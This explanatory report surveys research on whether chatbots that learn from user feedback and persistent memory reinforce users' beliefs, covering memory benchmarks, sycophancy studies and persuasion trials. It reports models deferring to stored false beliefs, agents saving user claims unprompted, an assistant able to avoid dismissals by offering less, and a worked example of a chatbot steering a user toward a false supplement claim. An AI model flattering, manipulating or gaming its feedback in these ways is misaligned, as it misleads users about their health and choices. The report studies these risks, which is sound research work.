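Because few users click on ratings, some researchers train chatbots on what users write after a reply. Jin and colleagues do this in two ways. If a user asks for a change, a model revises its earlier reply to make that change, and training favors the revision over the original. For requests without such a follow-up, the model writes 64 candidate replies, a reward model scores them against a summary of the user's preferences, and training favors the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. A model trained in the second way won 77.9 percent of comparisons on a standard test of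 following instructions.

This experiment could not reward influence over users, because it used stored conversations in which the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a Llama model. The new replies could not affect the users' next messages, so the method was open-loop. It would become a closed loop if a developer repeated the training on fresh conversations, because users would then be reacting to beliefs that earlier versions of the model had encouraged. Long chats would supply many of the corrections, since users were trying again with feedback in 83 percent of their messages after the fifth turn.

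*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of the method. The team, some of whom work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, used logs from shopping assistants that real customers had consulted. In the first stage of training, the model earns a higher reward the higher it ranks the product the customer bought. In the second stage, a copy of the model that has seen the customer's next message provides word-by-word corrections to the model's reply.

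Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing logs, but they want assistants to improve from their daily logs. That would make preference laundering possible, because if the assistant had talked customers into buying a product, the next version would learn to rank it higher for similar people. The method also discards messages in which a customer changes the subject or abandons the search, since they are little evidence of a recommendation's quality. That is reasonable for any single message, but it gives people who quietly leave less influence on the next version than people who stay and argue.

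### Adjusting to one user at a time

Per-user methods come closer to the loop that Chollet feared. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the language model fixed and represents each user by two lists of numbers, one for lasting preferences and one for the current session. The system uses these numbers to help choose which stored notes about the user's preferences to give the model.

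After every reply, a simple program scores the user's next message from −1 to 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower the score, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise it. In simplified form, the system then changes the user's numbers z by the rule

z ← z + k(r − b)(v − m)

Here r is the latest score, b is the user's running average, v represents the notes the system just used, and m is the average it would have expected to use. The factor k sets the step size and is smaller when the notes probably had little to do with the reaction. If the score is better than usual, z moves toward the notes just used, and the system becomes more likely to choose similar ones again.

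This system has all four parts of a loop for a single person. It observes the user's next message, acts by replying, updates the user's numbers, and uses the score as its objective. Hao and colleagues describe it as a closed loop. They tested it on mathematics and programming tasks with simulated users. It mainly saved the user effort, and it completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative.

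In such tests, the notes mostly record style preferences, such as wanting to see each step. A note that the user trusts herbal remedies could work the same way. If the chatbot used that note to endorse the supplement and the user thanked it, the system would become more likely to use the note again. Each update counts only the next message, so the updates don't directly reward convincing a doubter. But once the user held the belief, the system would keep catering to it, like the short-sighted learner in the toy example.

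Another approach has the system learn from corrections and disregard praise. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks a question when an instruction is unclear, acts, and rewrites its memory if the user corrects it. A bare "thank you" leaves the memory unchanged, which removes one reward for flattery. Liang and colleagues prove that, when instructions are otherwise clear, an agent makes at most about one mistake per change in a user's preferences if it updates after its first error following each change. An agent that takes no feedback after acting may go on making mistakes indefinitely. The proof treats every change of preference as the user's own, so an agent whose suggestions caused the changes would be credited with just as few mistakes.

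The only evidence from real users comes from *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), in which ten people used a desktop assistant called Coco for a week. Coco watches the screen, offers help when it predicts that the user would welcome it, and learns from whether the user accepts or dismisses the offer. It can learn by changing its instructions or by training a small add-on to the model. Over the week, its score on a measure that penalizes both unwanted offers and missed opportunities to help rose from 0.199 to 0.515, where 1 is perfect.

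Shao and colleagues foresaw the kind of evasion that Cursor encountered with Composer. An assistant that learns only from accepted and dismissed offers can avoid dismissals by offering less, so Coco also looks back for moments when the user seems to have needed help. It learns when to interrupt, which is very different from learning what to say about a contested question. Shao and colleagues showed that a system can adapt to one person's reactions within days, but they did not measure whether that person's beliefs changed.

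Per-user learning does not have to depend on how people react. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) also keeps its weights fixed and learns through memory, but its weakest form of feedback is a single bit recording whether a database ended up in the correct state after a task. Flattering the user cannot change that bit. This kind of check works for a refund or a change of address, but it is much harder to design one for a conversation about whether a partner is being unfaithful.

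## Does persistent memory feed users' beliefs back to them?

The research systems that adapt to one person rely largely on stored notes, and ordinary chatbots now keep notes on hundreds of millions of people. A note can reappear in the same person's next chat, whereas a rating affects only a later model.

### From a remark to a later reply

Memory works in four steps: extraction, storage, retrieval and insertion.

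In extraction, a language model reads a chat and writes down what looks useful for later. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the chatbot did this during the conversation by sending a sentence about the user to a program called the bio tool. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added a year later, that combines many past chats into a running summary of the user. OpenAI released a more capable version of this process in 2026.

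In storage, the notes may be a list of single facts, a set of short topic files or one continuous summary.

Retrieval selects notes for a new chat. The simplest method selects all of them, and *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many deployed systems do this. Other systems search for notes that resemble the user's question.

Insertion places the selected notes in front of the question, so the model's input is

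p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the notes, q is the question, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how this worked in ChatGPT, which added a detailed summary of earlier conversations to the input of every new chat. A model that receives only the summary cannot check whether the user was guessing, joking or repeating a doctor's diagnosis.

Suppose a user writes that their migraines have stopped since they began taking a herbal supplement. The chatbot answers that migraines often come and go, and that trials of the supplement found little effect. The extracted note omits these caveats and reads, "User takes a herbal supplement that prevents their migraines." A background summary then shortens the stored note to "manages migraines with a supplement." Six weeks later, the user asks whether to start a preventive drug that a doctor has prescribed,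 and retrieval finds the note because both texts mention migraines. With the note inserted into its prompt, the chatbot replies that the drug may be unnecessary, since the supplement already controls the problem.

If the user says they thought so too, the next extraction may produce a firmer note. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, each supporting fact multiplied the user's odds by 1.5. If each repetition had the same effect, a user who was 60 percent sure of a belief and heard it repeated in three later chats would become about 84 percent sure without any new evidence.

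### What the main assistants remember by default

In late 2026, most of the big consumer assistants remember things unless the user turns memory off. ChatGPT's memory is on by default, according to Popular Science. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for memory, depending on the user's plan and region.

Claude's memory is also on by default for individual users, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. It is off for Team and Enterprise accounts until an owner enables it. Claude saves topics during the conversation without being asked.

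When Google brought Gemini's memory of past chats to Britain, it turned the feature on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Gemini needs a person's consent to access their email and photos. Microsoft turns on personalization in Copilot by default wherever it offers the feature, but doesn't offer it in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Meta AI remembers details that users ask it to keep and others that it picks up from context, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025).

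The companies treat sensitive subjects differently. Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics unless the user opts in. Microsoft states that Copilot does not remember sensitive data. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. ChatGPT could therefore save the note about the supplement, while Claude's default settings should prevent this.

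Such rules protect privacy, but they screen out a false belief only when it concerns a listed subject. A user may wrongly think that a colleague is sabotaging them or that their business plan cannot fail. Claude's ordinary memory covers a user's projects and the people in their life, so it could plausibly store either belief.

### What ends up in the notes

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored. The notes came from the chat records of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained the records under European data protection law and donated them. In conversations where ChatGPT stored at least one note, about one in eleven user messages led to a note.

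ChatGPT created 96 percent of the notes without being asked. To measure this, the researchers searched the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory," and found them in only 84 cases. This search would miss requests worded unusually. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for misspellings and several languages in records from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and still found that ChatGPT had created more than 95 percent of notes unasked. OpenAI says this older form of memory relies on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, but such instructions accounted for very few notes in either study.

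Using GPT‑4o to sort the notes, Dash and colleagues also found that 52 percent contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. The category covers feelings, wishes and plans as well as beliefs, so at most 52 percent of the notes record beliefs.

Most of the notes (84 percent) were grounded directly in what the user had written, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT represents conversations faithfully. But accurate notes do little to prevent a feedback loop over beliefs, because a record of a user's mistaken remark becomes a false statement once the words "the user thinks" are dropped.

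Condensing a remark can also make it more definite. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory turned passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. If a person complains of forgetfulness during a bad week, ChatGPT might treat them in later chats as someone with a memory disorder. This matters for any belief that people try out before they settle on it, because a one-line note often leaves out the hesitation they expressed in the chat.

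Both sets of records show the older, list-like memory. OpenAI's background summaries depend even less on requests, because they are designed to collect whatever comes up naturally in conversation.

### Replies with and without a user's history

Notes matter only if they change what the chatbot writes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether they do, using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built on GPT‑4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, giving them a student's whole conversation history, a short memory profile drawn from it, or neither. Another model judged whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking, and replies that pointed out none counted as agreement.

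Memory profiles raised agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT‑4.1 Mini. For these three models, the short profile was associated with a larger increase than the full history. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose 25 percent with full histories but did not change significantly with profiles. GPT‑5.1's agreement did not change significantly with either.

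Part of the effect does not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable, and Gemini 9 percent, when the researchers supplied artificial conversations that did not come from any participant. Any long, friendly exchange in the input may make some models more accommodating. In the earlier simulation, this would correspond to a higher rate of sycophancy, π, without feeding back any particular belief.

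A separate test dealt more directly with beliefs. Two models explained political topics, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the chats. GPT‑4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. When a model did so, its explanations scored roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale. A loop through observation should behave this way, since the reply changes only if the system has detected the opinion. But an explanation can reflect a student's views and still be accurate, and the ratings do not distinguish accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

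After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Jain and colleagues' results fit the first claim but are mixed on the second, because profiles raised agreement in three of the five models, and the two OpenAI models were at the lower end. OpenAI was also describing ChatGPT as people used it, with the product's own notes and instructions, and published no figures.

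### When the stored belief is wrong

Several benchmarks from 2026 give a model notes that contain an opinion, then ask it a question whose answer should not depend on that opinion.

PersistBench contains 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 notes about an invented user. In 200 of them, the notes include a belief or personal attribute, and the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 97 percent on these cases. Another 200 cases test whether notes influence answers on unrelated topics, as when a user's school experiences affect an answer about their health. The median failure rate on those cases was 53 percent.

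The researchers selected cases that models handle badly, so these figures don't estimate how often chatbots fail in daily use. An automated search generated many combinations of notes and questions, scored how badly several models handled them, and developed new combinations from those handled worst. The researchers kept cases that models outside the search also failed. The results show that nearly every model can fail in this way, and they allow comparisons between models. GPT‑5.2 had the lowest failure rates.

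In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models without memory and with each of four kinds of memory system. They wrote 1,700 questions around 20 people whose long dialogues served as the chat history. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent, but more than half of the questions test for repetitive answers, so the overall drop is weak evidence about whether memory feeds users' beliefs back to them.

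The sycophancy questions, which contained a factual error related to the user's profile, are more relevant. GPT‑4o mini scored 81 out of 100 for resistance without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Qwen3‑32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60. The error was in the question either way, so the notes made the models less likely to correct errors they could otherwise have caught.

To see why, Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input when it computes the next word. After adjusting for length, text from memory received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also returned notes even when nothing relevant was stored, and the model then had to ignore them.

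One difficulty is that a note looks the same whether it records a preference or a claim. "User is vegetarian" should change which recipes the chatbot suggests, and OpenAI counts following such preferences as a mark of good memory. "User avoids vaccines because they cause illness" has the same form, but the chatbot should respect the person's right to decide without accepting the claim that vaccines cause illness. A model that has learned to use its notes may not distinguish the preference from the claim.

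### What the notes leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark called MIST to test whether the trouble comes from remembering itself or from the way notes compress a conversation. The comparison in OP-Bench cannot separate the two. They took 598 questions with known answers from existing tests of science, medicine and moral judgment. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception that points to a particular wrong answer.

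The researchers then put the original question to five models. In one condition the model saw the entire earlier conversation. In others it saw only what a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from that conversation. They counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly with no context. The results for GPT‑5.2 were:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral judgment |
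|---|---|---|
| Entire earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation also contains the misconception, usually at greater length, but it did far less damage than the notes. Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens (word fragments). Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 percent with the full chat to 40.2 percent with Mem0.

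Bensal and colleagues trace most of this to extraction. The memory systems tended to keep short snippets of what the user said and discard the assistant's objections. Their experiments varying how the assistant responded support this explanation. On the moral questions, Zep's error rate was 24.8 percent when the assistant had supported the misconception and 15.7 percent when it had pushed back, so Zep's notes preserved some of the disagreement. With Mem0, the rates were 43.7 and 42.1 percent. A chatbot using Mem0 could argue against a false belief for a whole conversation and then, in the next one, be given that belief as a plain fact about the user.

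Notes like those Mem0 kept would bring back the user's side of the argument but not the chatbot's own earlier messages, which were the strongest influence in the transcripts that Mehta and colleagues studied.

The harm was much smaller on factual questions than on moral ones. A model with accurate information about chemistry can disregard a wrong note, but it can easily mistake a note about the user's moral principles for a preference to respect. Bensal and colleagues used moral dilemmas on which people largely agree, so the answers were less arbitrary than this contrast may suggest. Even so, the finding implies that memory poses the greatest risk on questions where the model has no firm answer, which include most questions about a user's relationships and worries.

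### Memory also carries corrections

When the user in the MIST conversations admitted the mistake, the notes reflected the admission. Mem0's error rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent, and MemOS's from 31.0 to 5.8 percent. The user's explicit retraction reduced errors far more than the assistant's objections had.

Memory notes helped the model when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, notes of the user's correct belief led it to the right answer 72 to 87 percent of the time. On science questions the figure was about 40 percent, roughly the same as when the model had the whole conversation. Memory systems evidently pass on what the user thinks largely regardless of whether it is true, which is useful when the user knows more than the model.

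Users do not always tell the chatbot when they change their minds. If someone reads a leaflet, stops taking the supplement and never mentions it again, the old note stays the same. OpenAI's background process revises notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a completed one. The date is enough to show that a trip is over, but not that a user has stopped believing something.

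### Agents that write their own notes

PersistBench and OP-Bench supplied the notes or the dialogues they came from. Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would write down a user's claim unprompted and then rely on it. Each of their 1,600 tasks begins with a five-turn chat in which a user makes a claim. The software then deletes the conversation and opens a new one with three neutral questions. Only what the agent wrote in its profile, memory or skill files carries over.

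In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records it as the user's preference. In a new chat, someone asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client, who never held the user's belief, to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Mao and colleagues ran the tasks with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent of runs where it had not. The lower figure is well above zero because a model can side with the user's position based on the follow-up questions alone. When those questions concerned a different subject, a saved claim still raised the failure rate by about 20 percentage points.

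The agents chose which claims to save, so the runs with and without notes may differ in other ways. For example, an agent may be more likely to save a claim it already finds convincing. But one intervention suggests that the notes themselves matter. When the researchers firmly instructed an agent not to save such claims, failures returned to the level of runs without a note.

How much memory adds overall also depends on how often agents save such claims, which ranged from 10 to 73 percent of the time. If the 32.5-point gap between the two averages held for every model, an agent that saved 10 percent of the claims would fail about 3 points more often because of its notes, and one that saved 70 percent would fail about 23 points more often. The agent program also made a large difference. GLM‑5.1 had a failure rate of 70 percent in Hermes-Agent and 21 percent in OpenClaw.

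Some newer models fail much less often than their predecessors. In Hermes-Agent, GPT‑5.5 failed in 71 percent of runs and its successor, GPT‑6 Sol, in 15 percent. DeepSeek's newer model improved similarly, but MiniMax's hardly changed. Much of the other evidence comes from models released in 2025, so it probably overstates how readily the best current models defer to a note. Even in the newer generations, a saved claim more than doubled the failure rate.

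### Repairs at different steps

Researchers have tried to interrupt the process at several points. Dash and colleagues trained a model to reword users' questions so that they no longer reveal sensitive facts to the chatbot. More than 94 percent of the reworded questions kept their meaning and prevented the chatbot from attributing such facts to the user. The researchers built the model for privacy, but the same approach could keep a chatbot from observing a user's beliefs. It would not help when the user wants to discuss the belief itself.

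Bensal and colleagues changed the extraction step so that the memory system also processes the assistant's messages, and they tried summarizing the whole conversation instead of extracting snippets. Both changes reduced sycophancy, and the modified system recalled facts at least as well as existing ones. A summary can record that the user believes in the supplement and that the chatbot disagreed, which is much closer to what happened.

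Correcting a stored claim in memory works better than arguing with the agent. Mao and colleagues tested this with one model, MiniMax‑M3. Editing the note cut failures on the same subject from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9 to 31.6 percent in OpenClaw. The reduction was only about a sixth, probably largely because some failures occur even without a note.

Filtering after retrieval has been less successful. Hu and colleagues reordered, screened and compressed the notes before the model saw them, which recovered part of the lost performance but often made legitimate personalization worse. By then the note has lost its context, so a filter cannot detect from "prevents migraines" that anyone disputed the claim. The tests used different models and measures, so they do not establish a ranking, but they give developers reason to focus on what gets saved. Users who know to look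 can also inspect and delete notes themselves.

### Which parts of the loop memory supplies

Memory greatly extends *observation*. Without it, a chatbot can use only the current conversation, but with saved notes it can also use opinions the user expressed months ago. Memory also provides an *update*, because what a user says in one chat changes the input to the next. The *action* is still the reply, and there is strong evidence that notes alter replies for many models.

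The loop closes only if the notes change in response to how those replies affect the user. A note that the system saves once and inserts unchanged for a year influences every later chat, but the user's reactions do not alter it, so it works like the boiler on a timer. It may still keep a person close to an opinion they were beginning to outgrow. When the system rewrites its notes after each chat, the user's response to the last reply helps determine the next one, which closes the loop. The move from saved lists to continually updated summaries therefore brings ChatGPT nearer to a closed loop, though the summaries may also be more accurate.

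Memory has no *objective* of its own, since none of the four steps favors notes that make the user more approving or more convinced. OpenAI evaluates its system on whether the chatbot recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up with changes in the user's life. Choosing designs by that standard favors chatbots that use their notes. This could encourage them to overuse those notes, but it does not reward moving users toward a particular belief.

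An objective can come from elsewhere, such as training on ratings, which may reward replies that use notes to please the user. OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models if a user's data settings allow it, so a note written for one person's chats can enter the slower training loop that affects everyone's chats.

The evidence is weakest on how users respond when a chatbot repeats their beliefs to them. The benchmarks score replies to invented people, and the students in Jain and colleagues' study judged whether explanations matched their views, not whether their views had changed. If a chatbot tells a user that the supplement controls their migraines, the user may be reassured, or may remember making that claim and wonder why the chatbot treats it as fact.

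## Does personalization across sessions change what people think?

Several teams have run randomized trials of whether personalization changes what people think, and most found small effects or none. In these trials, which lasted from a few minutes to four weeks, researchers randomly gave people either a personalized chatbot or a plain one, then asked them what they thought. They need to ask because a note about a user can change a chatbot's reply without changing the user's mind.

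### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed every session.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. The plain one kept nothing between sessions. The memory-based one received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, which a language model updated at the end of each day. The survey-based one received a description that a model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's traits, habits and circumstances. That description stayed the same all week, so only the memory-based chatbot's input changed with what the user told it.

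People clearly noticed the personalization, but most of their attitudes changed similarly in all three groups. With each session, they felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations. Neither kind of personalization sped this up. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

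After the last session, the researchers tested whether people relied on the chatbot too much. It suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Those with the memory-based chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than those with the plain one. They accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average (d = 0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations), but accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake. The researchers also had not registered this test in advance and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the difference could easily be chance.

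In the chat logs, the number of personal details people disclosed rose by about 0.16 per session with the plain chatbot and 0.25 with the memory-based one, although both groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This analysis was also exploratory. If the difference is real, memory leads people to disclose more, which gives the chatbot more to remember and improves its observation of the user. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, similarly found that people wrote more about their bodies when the chatbot remembered measurements from a wearable device, though the amount of distress they expressed did not differ significantly.

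After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. By the end of the week, participants on average found it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, but those with a personalized chatbot supported the idea less than those with the plain one.

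The trial measured attitudes to the chatbot and its advice, not belief in particular claims. If someone started the week unsure whether a friend was taking advantage of them and ended it certain, none of the questions would have captured the change. The trial was also designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

### Four weeks with memory on or off

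*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest relevant trial. About 2,000 British adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy. The researchers also randomly switched memory on or off. With memory on, the chatbot received summaries of all the person's earlier conversations and instructions to use them.

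Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot's memory was on. When asked whether it seemed to remember them, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory on and 33.0 with it off. But memory did not make the chatbot more likable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on people's emotional or social health.

Personalization did change how people saw AI. With memory on, they rated the chatbot 3.0 points closer to a friend on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and said that AI assistants seemed 4.5 points more conscious. The chatbot's personality, which the researchers varied separately, had larger effects. Chatbots that sought a relationship with the user, for instance by showing emotion and claiming experiences of their own, scored 14.5 points higher on friendship and 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious than chatbots that avoided one. Part of the memory effect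 may be reasonable, since a chatbot that asks how a job interview went is behaving more like a friend, whether or not it is conscious.

A month of exposure may change beliefs in ways that a single conversation does not. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. People who had one conversation showed no detectable change, but they answered the question a month later, so an early effect could have faded.

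Kirk and colleagues also collected opinions on topics unrelated to AI. Participants in the policy group rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation, in which the chatbot argued for it. Every week, participants also discussed with the chatbot a moral dilemma and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have reserved the results on influence for a separate paper. This appears to be the only published trial to have measured such opinions over several weeks with memory randomly switched on and off, so it is the closest available test of whether memory changes what people believe.

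Repeated use of a chatbot can shift attitudes even if the chatbot has no memory. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further result from OpenAI's month-long study of 981 people, who had a short conversation with an AI every day. Their preferences about whom to confide in shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. A study of a chatbot with memory therefore needs a comparison group that chats just as often with a chatbot that has none.

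### Political arguments tailored to the reader

Researchers who study political persuasion routinely measure opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each chat, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Across the conditions tested, the chats moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

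The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments:

1. They put the person's initial rating, and the person's written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's views and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
3. They used a reward model that took the same information into account when choosing among possible replies.

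Pooled across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. The researchers estimated the effects of other changes in the same way:

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
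| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| GPT‑4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of the same model that differ in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. At the time, OpenAI was developing a general assistant and was already training GPT‑4o on which replies users preferred. This ordinary product development changed the model's persuasiveness about eight times as much as personalization did. The share of claims that checkers rated accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version. The comparison can't show whether user preferences caused either change.

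Other research on politics also found that tailoring adds little. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which highly customized messages and conversations with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument.

### A reward model for changed minds

The reward model in these experiments is the clearest case of a system whose objective is what people believe. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they knew the participant's opinion before and after. Given a conversation so far, hₜ, and a possible next reply, y, it estimates how persuasive that reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest score:

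yₜ = the draft y with the highest R(hₜ, y)

A reward model for thumbs-up ratings can choose replies in the same way, but its R predicts approval instead of a change in belief.

The persuasion reward model increased a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points across the open models. The falsehoods were probably a byproduct of making more claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

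Even this system lacked part of a feedback loop over beliefs. Its choice of reply depended on the user's messages, so the loop was closed within the chat. But the reward model stayed fixed after training, so the system never adjusted its scoring to the individual user. It also had no measure of how far its last reply had changed that user's beliefs.

The personalized version used R(hₜ, y, p), which adds a profile, p, to the calculation. The profile may have helped so little because the conversation already contained much of the same information. A person arguing about immigration soon reveals roughly where they stand, and the model can respond to that without a profile listing their age or party.

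### Trials in which personalization seemed to work

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, as listed in the 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after each debate, which took about ten minutes.

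People who debated the personalized GPT‑4 had 81.2 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human. This figure combines the effect of facing GPT‑4 with the effect of personalization. Isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing GPT‑4 with and without facts about its opponent. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7 percent higher odds with the facts than without them, and the plausible range, from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher, is compatible with either a large benefit from personalization or none.

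*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit. Across four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT tailored to the recipient's psychological profile were more influential than untailored messages. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the profiles covered traits such as personality and political ideology, and the outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they would pay or donate. A person can find an advertisement persuasive without changing any belief, so these results are hard to compare with before-and-after opinion ratings.

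In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), tailoring backfired. The researchers invented a city that was considering a flood barrier, so that none of the 407 participants would already have an opinion. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis.

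The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive, though one that was both tailored and warm did about as well. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each weakened the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Which assistant people used did not detectably change what they decided. With each assistant, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

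These results differ partly because "personalization" covers several methods. A chatbot can use a profile to choose its arguments, or only to add personal references to them. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring added about 21 words of analogies that had no bearing on the budget, and saying "based on your background" may have made people suspicious. The kind of information in the profile matters too. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that a person's age or party is useful only if the person cares about it, whereas personality and moral values are a better basis for tailoring. This could explain why Matz and colleagues found larger effects than Hackenburg and colleagues did.

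The other main reason is the choice of comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments in which personalization at first looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group that received untailored replies, they found no significant difference between tailored and untailored replies. Researchers who compare a personalized chatbot only with a human, or with no chatbot, can attribute persuasion to personalization that a plain chatbot would also have achieved.

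### Fixed tailoring and adaptive steering

Most of these trials tested fixed tailoring, in which the chatbot receives a profile of the user and does not update it in response to the effect of its replies. The profile is therefore open-loop. Chollet feared something closer to adaptive steering, in which each message depends on how the person responded to the last.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more a chatbot can change a user's mind by learning from their responses than by relying on their profile. Suppose a chatbot is meant to convince a user that a herbal supplement prevents migraines, and it has three kinds of argument: personal testimonials, research findings and distrust of drug companies. Testimonials work best on people with this user's profile. This user, however, is unmoved by testimonials, moves 1 point per session in response to research, and moves 5 points in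 response to distrust. Over ten sessions, a chatbot that relies on the profile gains nothing. A chatbot that tries each argument once and then sticks with the best one gains 6 points in the first three sessions and 35 in the other seven, or 41 in total.

The second chatbot needs an accurate measure of the user's beliefs after every session, but people give somewhat different answers to the same question on different days. If each measured change is typically off by 10 points, the chatbot would need about 50 sessions with each argument before the 4-point gap between research and distrust was twice its standard error. A chatbot that has to guess beliefs from ordinary messages would probably need more. Steering a single person by trial and error is therefore slow, unless the system can use what it has learned from thousands of similar people, as a reward model does.

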